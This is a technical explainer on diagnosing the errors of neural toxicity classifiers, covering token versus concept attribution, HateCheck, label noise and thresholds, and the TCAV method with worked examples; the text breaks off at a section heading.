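# Explaining the errors of neural text classifiers with human-understandable concepts

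## Why highlighted words do not explain an error

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts to fixed classes, such as spam and not spam, or toxic and non-toxic. Neural classifiers learn from labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rules they learn. When a classifier mislabels a text, its developers have to work out the reason themselves. They usually use token attribution, which scores each word by its contribution to the decision and highlights the highest-scoring words. Concept attribution, a newer method, scores properties of the text that people can name and recognise, such as "insult", "threat" or "negative emotion". Much of the research on such errors concerns toxicity detection, the automatic recognition of abusive comments.

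### From a text to a label

Most of the classifiers in this research build on BERT or RoBERTa, neural networks that learned general patterns of English from large text collections before being trained for a particular task. The classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer of the network then updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so "sick" can have different vectors in "you make me sick" and "my sister is sick". The network also adds a special token at the start of the text, and classifiers commonly use that token's vector from the last layer to represent the whole text.

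A final layer computes a logit, the raw score for a class, from the representation. In a model with a single logit z for "toxic", the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability, which is 0.62 for a text with a logit of 0.5 and 0.88 for a text with a logit of 2. The classifier then labels a text toxic if p is above a threshold, so both texts count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but neither does at 0.9.

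A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier labels toxic, and a false negative is a toxic text that it labels harmless. The right threshold for labeling a text toxic depends on which error does more damage. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) note that a platform worried about removing legitimate posts may want a high threshold, while finding every instance of abuse requires a low one.

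Overall accuracy hides much of this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 news-site comments and tested it on 4,000 others, of which it classified 94% correctly at a threshold of 0.5. But only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment harmless would have scored 92%. The classifier missed 120 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones, which means more than a third of its flags were wrong.

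### Toxicity and the Civil Comments data

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed the widely used detector Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one likely to drive people out of a discussion by being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that human raters could label a comment toxic just for being rude or just for being likely to drive people out, so the training labels do not match the published definition. Some of a detector's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about the label.

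Research in this field often uses Civil Comments, a dataset of more than 1.8 million public comments from about 50 news websites. Each comment has a toxicity value between 0 and 1, the share of raters who found it toxic, and further values for subtypes of toxicity: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. These subtypes are convenient for concept attribution because they are already labeled concepts. *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way to look for the words behind a detector's errors.

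To get yes-or-no labels, Garg and colleagues count a comment as toxic if its toxicity value exceeds 0.5, but count a subtype as present if its value is above 0. A comment can therefore be labeled an insult even if only a small minority of raters considered it one. In their training sample of 36,000 comments, half of them toxic, 17,741 count as insults and 5,499 as threats.

The classifier in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) still predicts the five subtypes, along with overall toxicity and "severe toxicity". The researchers left severe toxicity out of their combined scores because the validation data had so few positive examples of it, which shows how easily a rare concept can have too few examples to evaluate.

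### What moderators use in late 2026

Platforms adopted automated moderation quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. Many publishers and researchers used Perspective, which has scored comments for free since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and offers no direct help with migration.

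Hartmann and colleagues review the alternatives. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint with thirteen fixed categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights that take a written policy as part of their input. General-purpose language models are now used for moderation too. For example, in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, staff of the forum software Discourse point to an AI triage feature that each community can adapt to its needs.

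Language models make familiar mistakes when they moderate posts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to find toxic posts in Reddit communities that argue about AI. The model flagged 32 of the 654 posts that people had judged non-toxic. Thirteen of these criticised AI products or companies in strong or profane words, and nine disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone. Three reported harassment by the other side. The remaining seven were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks the writers aimed at themselves.

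Language models have not made smaller classifiers obsolete. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave the best toxicity results in a comparison that included language models, with an accuracy of 0.79. Newer language models may have overtaken it since. RoBERTa is also useful for studying errors because anyone can inspect its representations and gradients, and most concept methods require that access. A closed endpoint returns only scores or labels, and the model behind it can change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later version of Perspective that labelled about half as many prompts toxic in the same benchmark, so an explanation of the old version's errors would have been out of date without anyone knowing.

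### What token attribution measures

The simplest token attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a token's vector shifts slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline, such as a blank text, and moves in small steps to the real text. It adds up the gradients along the way and weights them by how far each token's vector has moved. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the players are tokens. To score a token, the method adds it to different subsets of the other tokens, records how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average. The number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so the common software, SHAP, uses a sample of them.

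Highlighted words do matter to a classifier's decision. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, blanked out tokens in order of their importance scores until the predicted label changed. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the label changed after 10% of the tokens on average when they were removed in SHAP order, compared with 58% in random order. To explain an error, however, an analyst also needs to know what about those words mattered.

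### What a highlight leaves open

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate speech detectors, includes 141 sentences that condemn hate by referring to it, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting", where the bracket stands for women, Muslims or another protected group. Two BERT classifiers classified about 29% of these sentences correctly. Perspective's identity-attack score, with a cut-off of 50%, classified 18.4% correctly in December 2020. All three classified between 84% and 96% of openly hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting", correctly.

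Suppose a token method highlights "disgusting" in the misclassified sentence. The detector may have detected an insult but not the speaker's objection to it. It may have learned to associate words of disgust and anger with abuse, in which case it might also flag a complaint about disgusting weather. Or the mention of a group may have raised the score so far that any harsh word would have pushed it over the threshold. The highlight is compatible with all three explanations, and each calls for different training examples.

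Other sentences in the suite show that this is a practical problem. One of the BERT classifiers correctly labelled only 20.6% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]", while Perspective correctly labelled 84.1%. Mentioning a group was therefore usually enough for the BERT classifier to flag a statement. Both systems fail on the sentence about "disgusting", but very probably for different reasons. Röttger and colleagues caution that such tests give only indirect evidence about the source of a weakness.

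Different token methods also produce different explanations. Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to their RoBERTa detector, mostly to examine its errors. On false positives, SHAP tended to put the weight on single charged words, such as profanity or political terms, as in a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients spread the weight over many more tokens. For one comment that the detector correctly passed as harmless, its top tokens were "away", "war", "to" and "firms", with "http" a little further down, a list that is of very little use to a moderator.

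Dhara and Sheth see a trade-off between clear explanations and explanations that account for context. Their evidence is thin. They judged the attributions by eye and did not measure faithfulness, which is the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes. The word scores they print for the two methods come from different comments, and they do not say how many of the 238 errors follow the pattern. Even so, an analyst who relies on SHAP will blame a trigger word, while one who relies on Integrated Gradients will find no word that is clearly to blame.

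Zafar and colleagues found that two nearly equivalent classifiers also often highlight different words. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers, using four pretrained networks and four datasets. For texts that both classifiers in a pair labeled the same way, they compared the quarter of tokens ranked most important by each. With Integrated Gradients, these tokens overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 50% between a trained classifier and one with untrained final layers. SHAP distinguished the two cases better, with overlaps of 65% and 29%. One possible cause of the differences is redundancy. A review may praise a film in five places, and two classifiers can rely on different ones. Each highlight could then be accurate for its own model but still be a poor guide to why classifiers of this type fail.

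### Concepts, and what it means for one to matter

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) defines concepts broadly as the basic units that people can interpret, which may be words, phrases, sentences or abstract entities, and works with phrases. A highlighted phrase gives more context than a highlighted word, but the reader still has to guess which of its properties affected the prediction. In the narrow sense, concepts are abstract, and these are the useful ones for studying errors. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), for example, uses levels of sentiment as concepts. It requires a concept to be meaningful, coherent and important for the task, criteria that come from earlier work on images.

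A concept attribution is a score for how much a concept contributed to one decision or to a class of decisions. One common method represents the concept as a direction in the model's representation space, called a concept activation vector, and measures how the logit changes along that direction. The word "important" blurs several distinctions that affect what a high score means.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour across a dataset. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example "I know these people. They are disgusting." Replacing the last word with a harmless one removes the abuse, so negative emotion is decisive in this text. Across all texts, however, negative emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse. Offensive jokes and stereotypes can be abusive without any negative emotion word, and the sentence "We should admit that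 in our society, they are oppressed" contains one without being abusive. A classifier that always treats negative emotion as abuse will flag people who describe their own mistreatment.

A concept can also be present in a representation without being used in the decision. Researchers test for presence by training a second, small classifier to predict the concept from the representation, a technique known as probing. For example, probes can recover the length or tense of a sentence from BERT's representations, but this does not mean that a toxicity detector uses tense to flag comments. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a probe may pick up a correlation that the original model never uses. To show that a model uses a concept such as "insult" or "negative emotion", an analyst has to show that the output responds to it.

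Finally, importance can mean necessity or sufficiency. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, explain the difference with the sentence "I hate women". In a good hate speech detector, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. To estimate necessity, they replace the word, alone or together with others, and see how often the prediction changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, replace other parts of the sentence, and see how often the prediction stays the same. They generate the replacements with a language model they trained on harmless texts, so the altered sentences stay reasonably natural.

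They compared six BERT classifiers on sentences about women and Muslims. Two of the classifiers, which learned from different Twitter datasets with labels for abuse, show why a single importance score is not enough:

| Result for the word "Muslims" | Founta data | Davidson data |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP score in hateful sentences | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Necessity in hateful sentences | 0.65 | 0.83 |
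| Sufficiency in hateful sentences | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Share of neutral or positive sentences flagged | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The two classifiers look alike under SHAP, but the first flags more than three times as many harmless sentences about Muslims as the second. The sufficiency score reveals this difference. The evidence comes from short template sentences and two groups, so the exact figures may not hold for real comments.

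Necessity and sufficiency improve on a plain highlight, but here they still describe individual words. A high sufficiency score for "disgusting" would not show whether the detector responds to insults or to negative emotion in general. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore apply these measures to concepts. They use the term "false global sufficiency" for cases where a classifier has wrongly learned that a concept determines the label regardless of context, such as when it labels any comment expressing negative emotion as abusive.

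## Collecting the errors and defining the concepts

To find out why a classifier makes mistakes, an analyst needs a set of texts it misclassified and, for each suspected concept, a set of texts that illustrate it. The choice of either set can distort the diagnosis before the analyst computes any attributions.

### Separating false positives from false negatives

One concept can be involved in both false positives and false negatives. A detector that puts too much weight on insults may flag a comment that quotes one and miss hostile comments that contain none. Averaging the concept's influence over both kinds of error gives an intermediate figure that describes neither accurately.

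False positives and false negatives often have different causes too. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, the examples of false positives include strongly dismissive rhetoric. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) gives an example of a false negative, "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china". The tweet has no swear word or direct insult, and a reader needs to know about the pandemic to see the hostility.

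Some detectors make mostly one kind of error. According to figures from Röttger and colleagues, about 69% of Perspective's errors on HateCheck were false positives, while about 94% of the errors made by SiftNinja, another commercial moderation system, were false negatives.

The mix of false positives and false negatives also depends on how many toxic texts the test set contains. Garg and colleagues tested their RoBERTa detector on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, and found 71 false positives and 161 false negatives. If only 8% of the comments had been toxic, as in Dhara and Sheth's data, the same error rates would have produced about 131 false positives and 26 false negatives. A balanced test set can therefore make missed abuse look like the main problem when most of the errors moderators would see are wrongly flagged comments.

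### How the threshold decides what counts as an error

Suppose a detector gives two comments a toxicity probability of 0.3, and only one of them is toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the toxic comment. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 corrects that error but wrongly flags the other comment, so the analyst has a false positive to explain instead of a false negative, even though the model has not changed.

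Researchers do use thresholds that low. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study on detecting toxic words in programmers' code reviews, reports that the best thresholds for five neural models were between 0.10 and 0.17. In its error analysis, RoBERTa made mistakes in 3,406 of 39,438 sentences at a threshold of 0.12. In one case it discusses, a reviewer had used the word "stupid" about themselves.

Concept attributions usually explain the logit, which does not depend on the threshold, so it helps to record the model's score with each error. At a threshold of 0.5, a false positive with a score of 0.51 might disappear if the threshold were raised slightly. One with a score of 0.99 is more likely to reflect a concept that the model has learned wrongly.

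### Errors that come from the labels

Some errors reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the data. Suppose 12 of 25 raters, or 48%, call a comment toxic. With a label cut-off of 0.5, the comment is labelled non-toxic. If the detector gives it a probability of 0.55 and flags it, this counts as a false positive, even though the detector's estimate is only 0.07 above the share of raters who called it toxic. If one more rater had called it toxic, the share would have been 52% and the same prediction would have been correct.

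Such labels depend heavily on chance. If every new rater has a 48% probability of calling this comment toxic, most of a second panel of 25 would call it toxic about 42% of the time. An analyst looking for the concept behind this "error" is trying to explain a judgement that almost half the raters shared.

One remedy is to keep only texts on which people agree. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) limited a test set to the 2,465 non-sarcastic news comments on which all annotators agreed. This reduces noise but also removes hard cases, which may include many of the errors analysts want to understand. For example, many of the false positives in *Anti-AI in the Wild* were strong criticism, on which raters are also likely to disagree. Analysts could instead put disputed comments in a separate group and check whether the diagnosis changes without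 them.

### Why familiar test data hide errors

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. Garg and colleagues' detector reached 97.68% accuracy on such a set, which they took as a sign that the training and test sets were very similar. This left them 232 errors to study, which makes for small groups once the errors are divided by type and by concept. For example, if threats were as common among the 71 false positives as in the training data, only about 11 of those comments would contain one.

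The errors that remain may also be unrepresentative. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model can do deceptively well by learning a simple rule that happens to work in both the training and test data. For example, if a dataset contains no harmless uses of slurs, a detector that labels every text containing a slur as hateful will make no errors on those texts in the test.

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko show that testing a classifier on text similar to its training data can fail to reveal its errors. They trained an abuse detector on Wikipedia comments and measured its F1-score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of abuse it finds. It scored 0.82 on other Wikipedia comments but 0.27 on pandemic-era tweets about East Asia. Only 8% of the hostile tweets in a sample they labelled by hand were explicitly abusive, and the Wikipedia score gave little indication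 that the detector would miss the rest.

Garg and colleagues later tested the detector on 200 comments from a different dataset, by the company Surge AI, and the F1-score fell to 0.91. For this experiment they also trained the detector on 4,000 comments instead of 36,000, so the new dataset may not be the only reason for the drop. The detector made just 18 errors in this test, nine of each kind.

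### HateCheck's paired tests

A challenge set can supply errors that ordinary test data lack. To build HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They listed 59 things a detector should handle and kept 29, each with its own test. Eighteen tests consist of hateful sentences and eleven of harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. The researchers generated most sentences by inserting the names of seven protected groups into templates.

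Five annotators labelled each sentence in HateCheck. The researchers removed 22 sentences on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other sentences from the same templates, leaving 3,728. They had already excluded humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The labels are therefore unusually reliable, but HateCheck doesn't test how a detector handles jokes.

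Two of the tests are especially useful for studying a concept. Test F2 contains 140 hateful sentences like "[group] are disgusting", and test F21 contains sentences that condemn such remarks. Nejadgholi and colleagues combined the two in their 2023 study of negative emotion. They list 140 cases for each test, although the original paper counts 141 for F21.

Both halves contain the same concept, a protected group described in harsh terms, so a detector has to use the context to tell them apart. A detector that labels every sentence containing the concept as hate will get half of them right.

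| System | Correct on F2 (hateful) | Correct on F21 (harmless) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson data | 88.6% | 29.1% | 59% |
| BERT, Founta data | 84.3% | 29.8% | 57% |
| Perspective | 95.7% | 18.4% | 57% |
| SiftNinja | 0.0% | 79.4% | 40% |

The first three systems do only slightly better than that. SiftNinja's high score on the condemnations in F21 is not evidence that it understands context, because it missed every hateful sentence in F2. These results depend on the threshold, so Nejadgholi and colleagues measured the accuracy of their own classifiers at every possible threshold.

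A good result on HateCheck shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes detectors trained over several rounds on texts that people wrote to fool earlier versions. The later versions scored higher on HateCheck overall than all four systems in the table. But some of the training texts exploited the same kinds of weakness that HateCheck tests, so the researchers warn that HateCheck may not have been a truly independent test.

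### Finding groups of errors automatically

HateCheck can reveal only weaknesses that its designers thought of. Slice discovery algorithms search a model's results for groups of similar inputs on which it often fails. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, add plain-language descriptions of these groups, in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text in a validation set into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups texts with similar vectors. The method keeps the groups in which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
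2. A language model reads examples from each group and describes what they have in common.
3. A second language model checks which texts fit the description. The description has to fit more than 80% of the texts in the group and less than 20% of those outside it. If it fails, the first model revises it, for up to five rounds.
4. The developers use the description to generate new training examples, or to choose unlabelled texts for people to label, and then retrain the classifier.

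Menon and Srivastava tested the method on news articles, questions and tweets about COVID-19. For news, the small classifier DistilBERT started at 75.8% accuracy. It reached 80.7% with 1,000 synthetic texts modelled on examples from the groups, and 83.4% with 1,000 based on the descriptions. For questions and tweets, the descriptions improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over the examples, which is within the variation between training runs.

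In a human evaluation, participants were also over 25% better, in relative terms, at identifying new texts of the problematic kind when they had a description instead of example texts. However, none of the three datasets concerned toxicity. The clustering may work less well on toxicity data, because embeddings tend to group texts by topic, while people condemn hateful remarks in discussions of any topic.

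*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) characterizes errors by combinations of tokens that distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones, rather than by free descriptions. This ties each finding to specific words, but the analyst then has to work out which concept the words share.

A convincing description can still be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an image model. The researchers showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where the model failed to detect an object. Each group came from one of two slice discovery algorithms, Domino or PlaneSpot, or was a random sample of errors. The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct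 if the model's accuracy on the new photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

Among the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions of groups found by the two algorithms. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms had found.

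Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms' search for errors misleads people. A group may contain the snowy photographs that the model got wrong but omit many that it got right, so snow looks like the problem. The check in *DISCERN* does not rule this out, because it compares a description with a group of texts, not with the classifier's results on new texts. Before treating "comments that quote an insult" as a weakness, an analyst should therefore collect new comments of that kind and measure the error rate. A high rate would show that the detector often fails on them, and concept attribution could then help explain why.

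### Choosing or writing examples of a concept

Most concept methods learn a concept from example texts, so the examples define it. Some methods discover concepts in the data without a predefined list, but analysts who already suspect a particular concept usually supply examples of it.

The most direct way to define a concept is to pick real texts by hand. In their 2022 study of pandemic-era abuse, Nejadgholi and colleagues used 100 tweets for each concept. They counted abuse as explicit if it contained profanity, insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic, and as implicit otherwise. Judging from the size of their datasets, they had to label roughly 1,200 abusive tweets. This is far less work than labelling a full training set, but it requires careful readers, and someone has to repeat it for every new concept.

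Real texts also have properties the analyst did not choose. Tweets that abuse Asian people over COVID-19 are also about COVID-19, so a method could mistake the topic for the abuse. The researchers therefore added a control concept made of harmless tweets about the pandemic, and none of their classifiers associated it with abuse.

The source of the examples can also matter. The researchers took examples of implicit anti-Asian abuse from two datasets and measured how often each set pushed the Wikipedia-trained detector towards "abusive". One set did so for an average of 0% of test inputs and the other for 32%, but neither result differed significantly from the result for random tweets.

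Some methods also need texts without the concept for comparison. Nejadgholi and colleagues first used random texts for this, but they could not reproduce their results because these varied too much with the choice of texts. They then switched to a version of the method that defines the concept from its examples alone.

Templates give the analyst more control. *Towards Procedural Fairness* puts adjectives into the sentence "They are [word]" to represent five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. It starts with a lexicon of 20,000 English words rated by people and keeps those that mostly occur as adjectives. For each level, it then selects the 100 most frequent adjectives that can describe people. This takes little effort once a suitable lexicon exists, and nobody has to label the sentences for toxicity.

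The drawback is that every example has the same structure, so a method may learn to recognise very short sentences that begin with "They are" instead of negative sentiment. The researchers could check for this because they put neutral and positive words in the same template. The classifier did not respond to those sentences, which suggests that the structure alone had no effect. They caution that they tested only one construction. "They are terrible" may not represent sentences such as "I am sick of this", in which writers describe their own feelings.

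Word lists can also combine different meanings under one name. The 2023 study by Nejadgholi and colleagues uses a lexicon of emotions, and both "scary" and "threatened" appear in its examples for fear. But "They are scary" presents people as a danger, while "They are threatened" presents them as possible victims. If a detector responds to only one of these sentences, an average score for "fear" will hide the difference.

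"Muslims are terrible" contains both a negative word and a religious group, so either could cause a strong response. An analyst can separate the two effects by replacing "terrible" with neutral and positive words.

### Using labels from a dataset or a language model

If a dataset already has labels for concepts, an analyst can get thousands of examples without further labelling. Garg and colleagues use the Civil Comments subtypes in this way. But the analyst is then limited to the concepts that the dataset's designers chose. The subtypes include insults and threats but not quotation, sarcasm or condemnation of abuse, which an analyst often needs to explain a false positive.

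The cut-off for these labels needs care because Garg and colleagues count a subtype as present at any value above 0, while the toxicity label it is supposed to explain requires a much higher value. Suppose one of the 25 raters in the earlier example also called the comment an insult. That single vote would give it an insult value of 0.04 and make it an example of "insult", even though the twelve votes for toxicity, a value of 0.48, are too few to label it toxic.

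This rule magnifies occasional mistakes. If each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly marking a comment as a threat, the chance that at least one of ten raters does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 25 raters it is about 72%. A concept model trained on such labels may learn what a few people might see as a threat, so false positives may appear to contain threats that most readers would not recognise.

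A higher cut-off makes the labels stricter but can leave too few examples. In the full Civil Comments training set, only eight comments have a "severe toxicity" value above 0.5. Analysts could keep the original shares instead of turning them into yes-or-no labels, or repeat the analysis with several cut-offs.

A concept may also be hard to distinguish from the class itself. The training sample of Garg and colleagues contains almost as many insults as toxic comments. If these are largely the same comments, a model trained to recognise insults will learn to detect something close to general toxicity, and "insult" will seem to explain almost every decision. These counts do not show how far the two groups overlap, so an analyst should check how many non-toxic comments contain each concept.

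Language models can label texts for concepts that a dataset's annotations don't cover. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) asks the model whether a comment is hateful, offensive or toxic, defines each term, and requests a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. An analyst could ask about sarcasm or quoted insults in the same way. Language models can also write examples of a concept. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses one to create a "neutral" concept for a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments. Both approaches save a lot of reading, but the results depend on the wording of the prompt, and generated examples may share a style that a concept method captures instead of the concept.

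A language model may also make the same mistakes as the detector under study. In one sample in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the model flagged 3.1% of posts as toxic, while people marked 1.8%. Even if the model found every post that people had marked, about 42% of its flags would be wrong judged by the human labels. If a model applies the label "insult" too broadly in the same way, many of its examples of insults will be strong criticism instead. The analysis may then attribute a false positive to insults when the comment contains none, and an analyst who has not read a sample of the labelled texts will have no reason to doubt the result.

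## Measuring a concept's influence with activation vectors

Once an analyst has example texts for a concept such as "insult", they can test whether the classifier's output responds to that concept. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They developed it for image classifiers, and their standard example measures how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The method requires access to the network's inner layers but no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned.

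### From example texts to a score

For a toxicity detector and the concept "insult", the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the detector.
2. Collect texts that contain insults and a set of random texts. Run both through the detector and record the representation that the chosen layer computes for each text.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of representations. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in a space with many dimensions. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the insults.
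4. For each text in a set of inputs, calculate the conceptual sensitivity, which is the rate at which the "toxic" logit changes as the text's representation moves along the CAV.
5. Combine the sensitivities into one score for the whole set.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random texts, and compare the scores with those of random concepts, which are groups of texts with nothing particular in common.

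Step 3 is an ordinary probe and shows only whether the representation contains the concept. Step 4 connects the concept to the output. If f(x) is the representation of text x, h is the part of the network between the chosen layer and the logit, and v is the CAV, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each number in the representation. The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the results. Two scores summarise the sensitivities:

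Direction score = (number of inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of all inputs)

Magnitude score = (sum of all positive S(x)) / (number of all inputs)

Kim and colleagues used the direction score, usually called the TCAV score, and noted that other measures could account for the size of the sensitivities. Nejadgholi and colleagues added the magnitude score in their 2023 study of negative emotion.

Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. With a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), four texts might give these results:

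| Text | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 | −1.0 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.12 + 0.32 | 0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the direction score is 0.75. The magnitude score is (2.0 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.725.

A sensitivity is a rate of change, so it describes the effect of small movements. Moving text A's representation by 0.1 along the CAV would raise its logit by about 0.2. If the logit started at 0.5, the probability of "toxic" would rise from 0.62 to 0.67. Adding an insult to the text could move the representation much further and in other directions.

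The direction score treats texts A and D alike, although A is ten times as sensitive. The magnitude score captures this difference but leaves out text B, where moving towards the concept lowers the logit. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) averages all the signed sensitivities, which would give 0.475 here. But positive and negative values can cancel out, hiding a concept that has strong but opposite effects on different texts. Keeping the individual sensitivities is therefore useful when studying errors.

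The magnitude score also depends on the scale of the representation. If one network's representations were ten times as large as another's and the weights that follow them were a tenth as large, the two networks would make identical predictions, but the first would have a tenth of the second's sensitivity. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend their scores for comparing classifiers, not as absolute measures, but comparing magnitude scores assumes that the classifiers' representations have similar scales.

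### Comparing the score with random concepts

Any two groups of texts will produce a CAV, even if both are random. In the 2023 study, each linear classifier was trained to separate 50 concept texts from 200 random ones. The base version of RoBERTa represents each text with 768 numbers. When there are more numbers than texts, a hyperplane that separates the groups perfectly almost always exists, whatever the texts are about. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that a CAV is meaningful. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) instead measures accuracy on a quarter of the examples, which are kept out of training.

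Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by repeating the procedure with different random examples, typically 500 times, and using a t-test to check whether the average direction score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The melanoma study instead compares each concept with random concepts. It computes 20 scores for the concept, drawing new concept examples and new random examples each time, and 20 more by comparing one random set with other random sets. It then applies Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to vary by different amounts. Because it tests seven concepts, it also corrects for the possibility that one of them passes the test by chance.

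The number of runs affects whether a difference between a concept's scores and those of random concepts is statistically significant. If a concept always scores 1, while random concepts average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, five runs of each give a t-value of about 1.7, which is not significant. With 20 runs, the t-value is about 3.4, which is significant. With 1,000 runs it would be about 24, but if every run samples from the same hundred concept texts, the extra runs cannot make up for texts that represent the concept poorly.

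Sorting other inputs by their similarity to a CAV is a simple way to see what it has captured. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes. An analyst can likewise sort comments by an "insult" CAV and read those at the top.

### Two versions for RoBERTa classifiers

Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted TCAV to RoBERTa abuse detectors. They represent a text by the vector of the special token at its start, so h is the small classification head that turns this vector into a logit. They use 2,000 random tweets as inputs, whereas Kim and colleagues use only members of the class under study. The score therefore measures how often moving a random tweet's representation towards the concept would raise the logit for abuse.

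Nejadgholi and colleagues constructed the CAVs differently in their 2022 and 2023 studies. In 2022, after separators gave irreproducible results, they instead averaged the representations of five randomly chosen concept examples, and did this 1,000 times for each concept. The 2023 study went back to separators.

| | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a CAV | Average of concept examples | Normal of a linear separator |
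| Texts used for each CAV | 5 concept texts | 50 concept texts and 200 random texts |
| Average direction score of random concepts | 0.00 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

A direction score of 0.6 would be far above the random level in the first study but unremarkable in the second, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The test against 0.5 also doesn't work for averages, because a random concept that reliably scores 0.00 would count as significant.

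The difference arises because an average of insults points from the origin of the representation space to where the insults lie, so it includes everything they share with other texts. A separator responds only to what distinguishes insults from other texts.

Suppose the average representation is (−3, 1) for random texts and (−2, 1.5) for insults, and the gradient is (1, 1) for every input. The average of the insults gives a sensitivity of −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the direction score is 0. The direction from the random texts to the insults is (1, 0.5), which gives a sensitivity of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 before scaling and a direction score of 1, even though the detector and the insults are the same.

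This probably also explains the scores of 0.00. If the classification head is roughly linear, the sensitivity to an average of texts is roughly the average logit of those texts, minus a constant. Most random tweets are harmless and have negative logits, so unless the constant is large, the sensitivity is negative for every input. By the same reasoning, a concept's high score may reflect little more than the classifier already flagging most of the concept examples.

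### When every text has the same sensitivity

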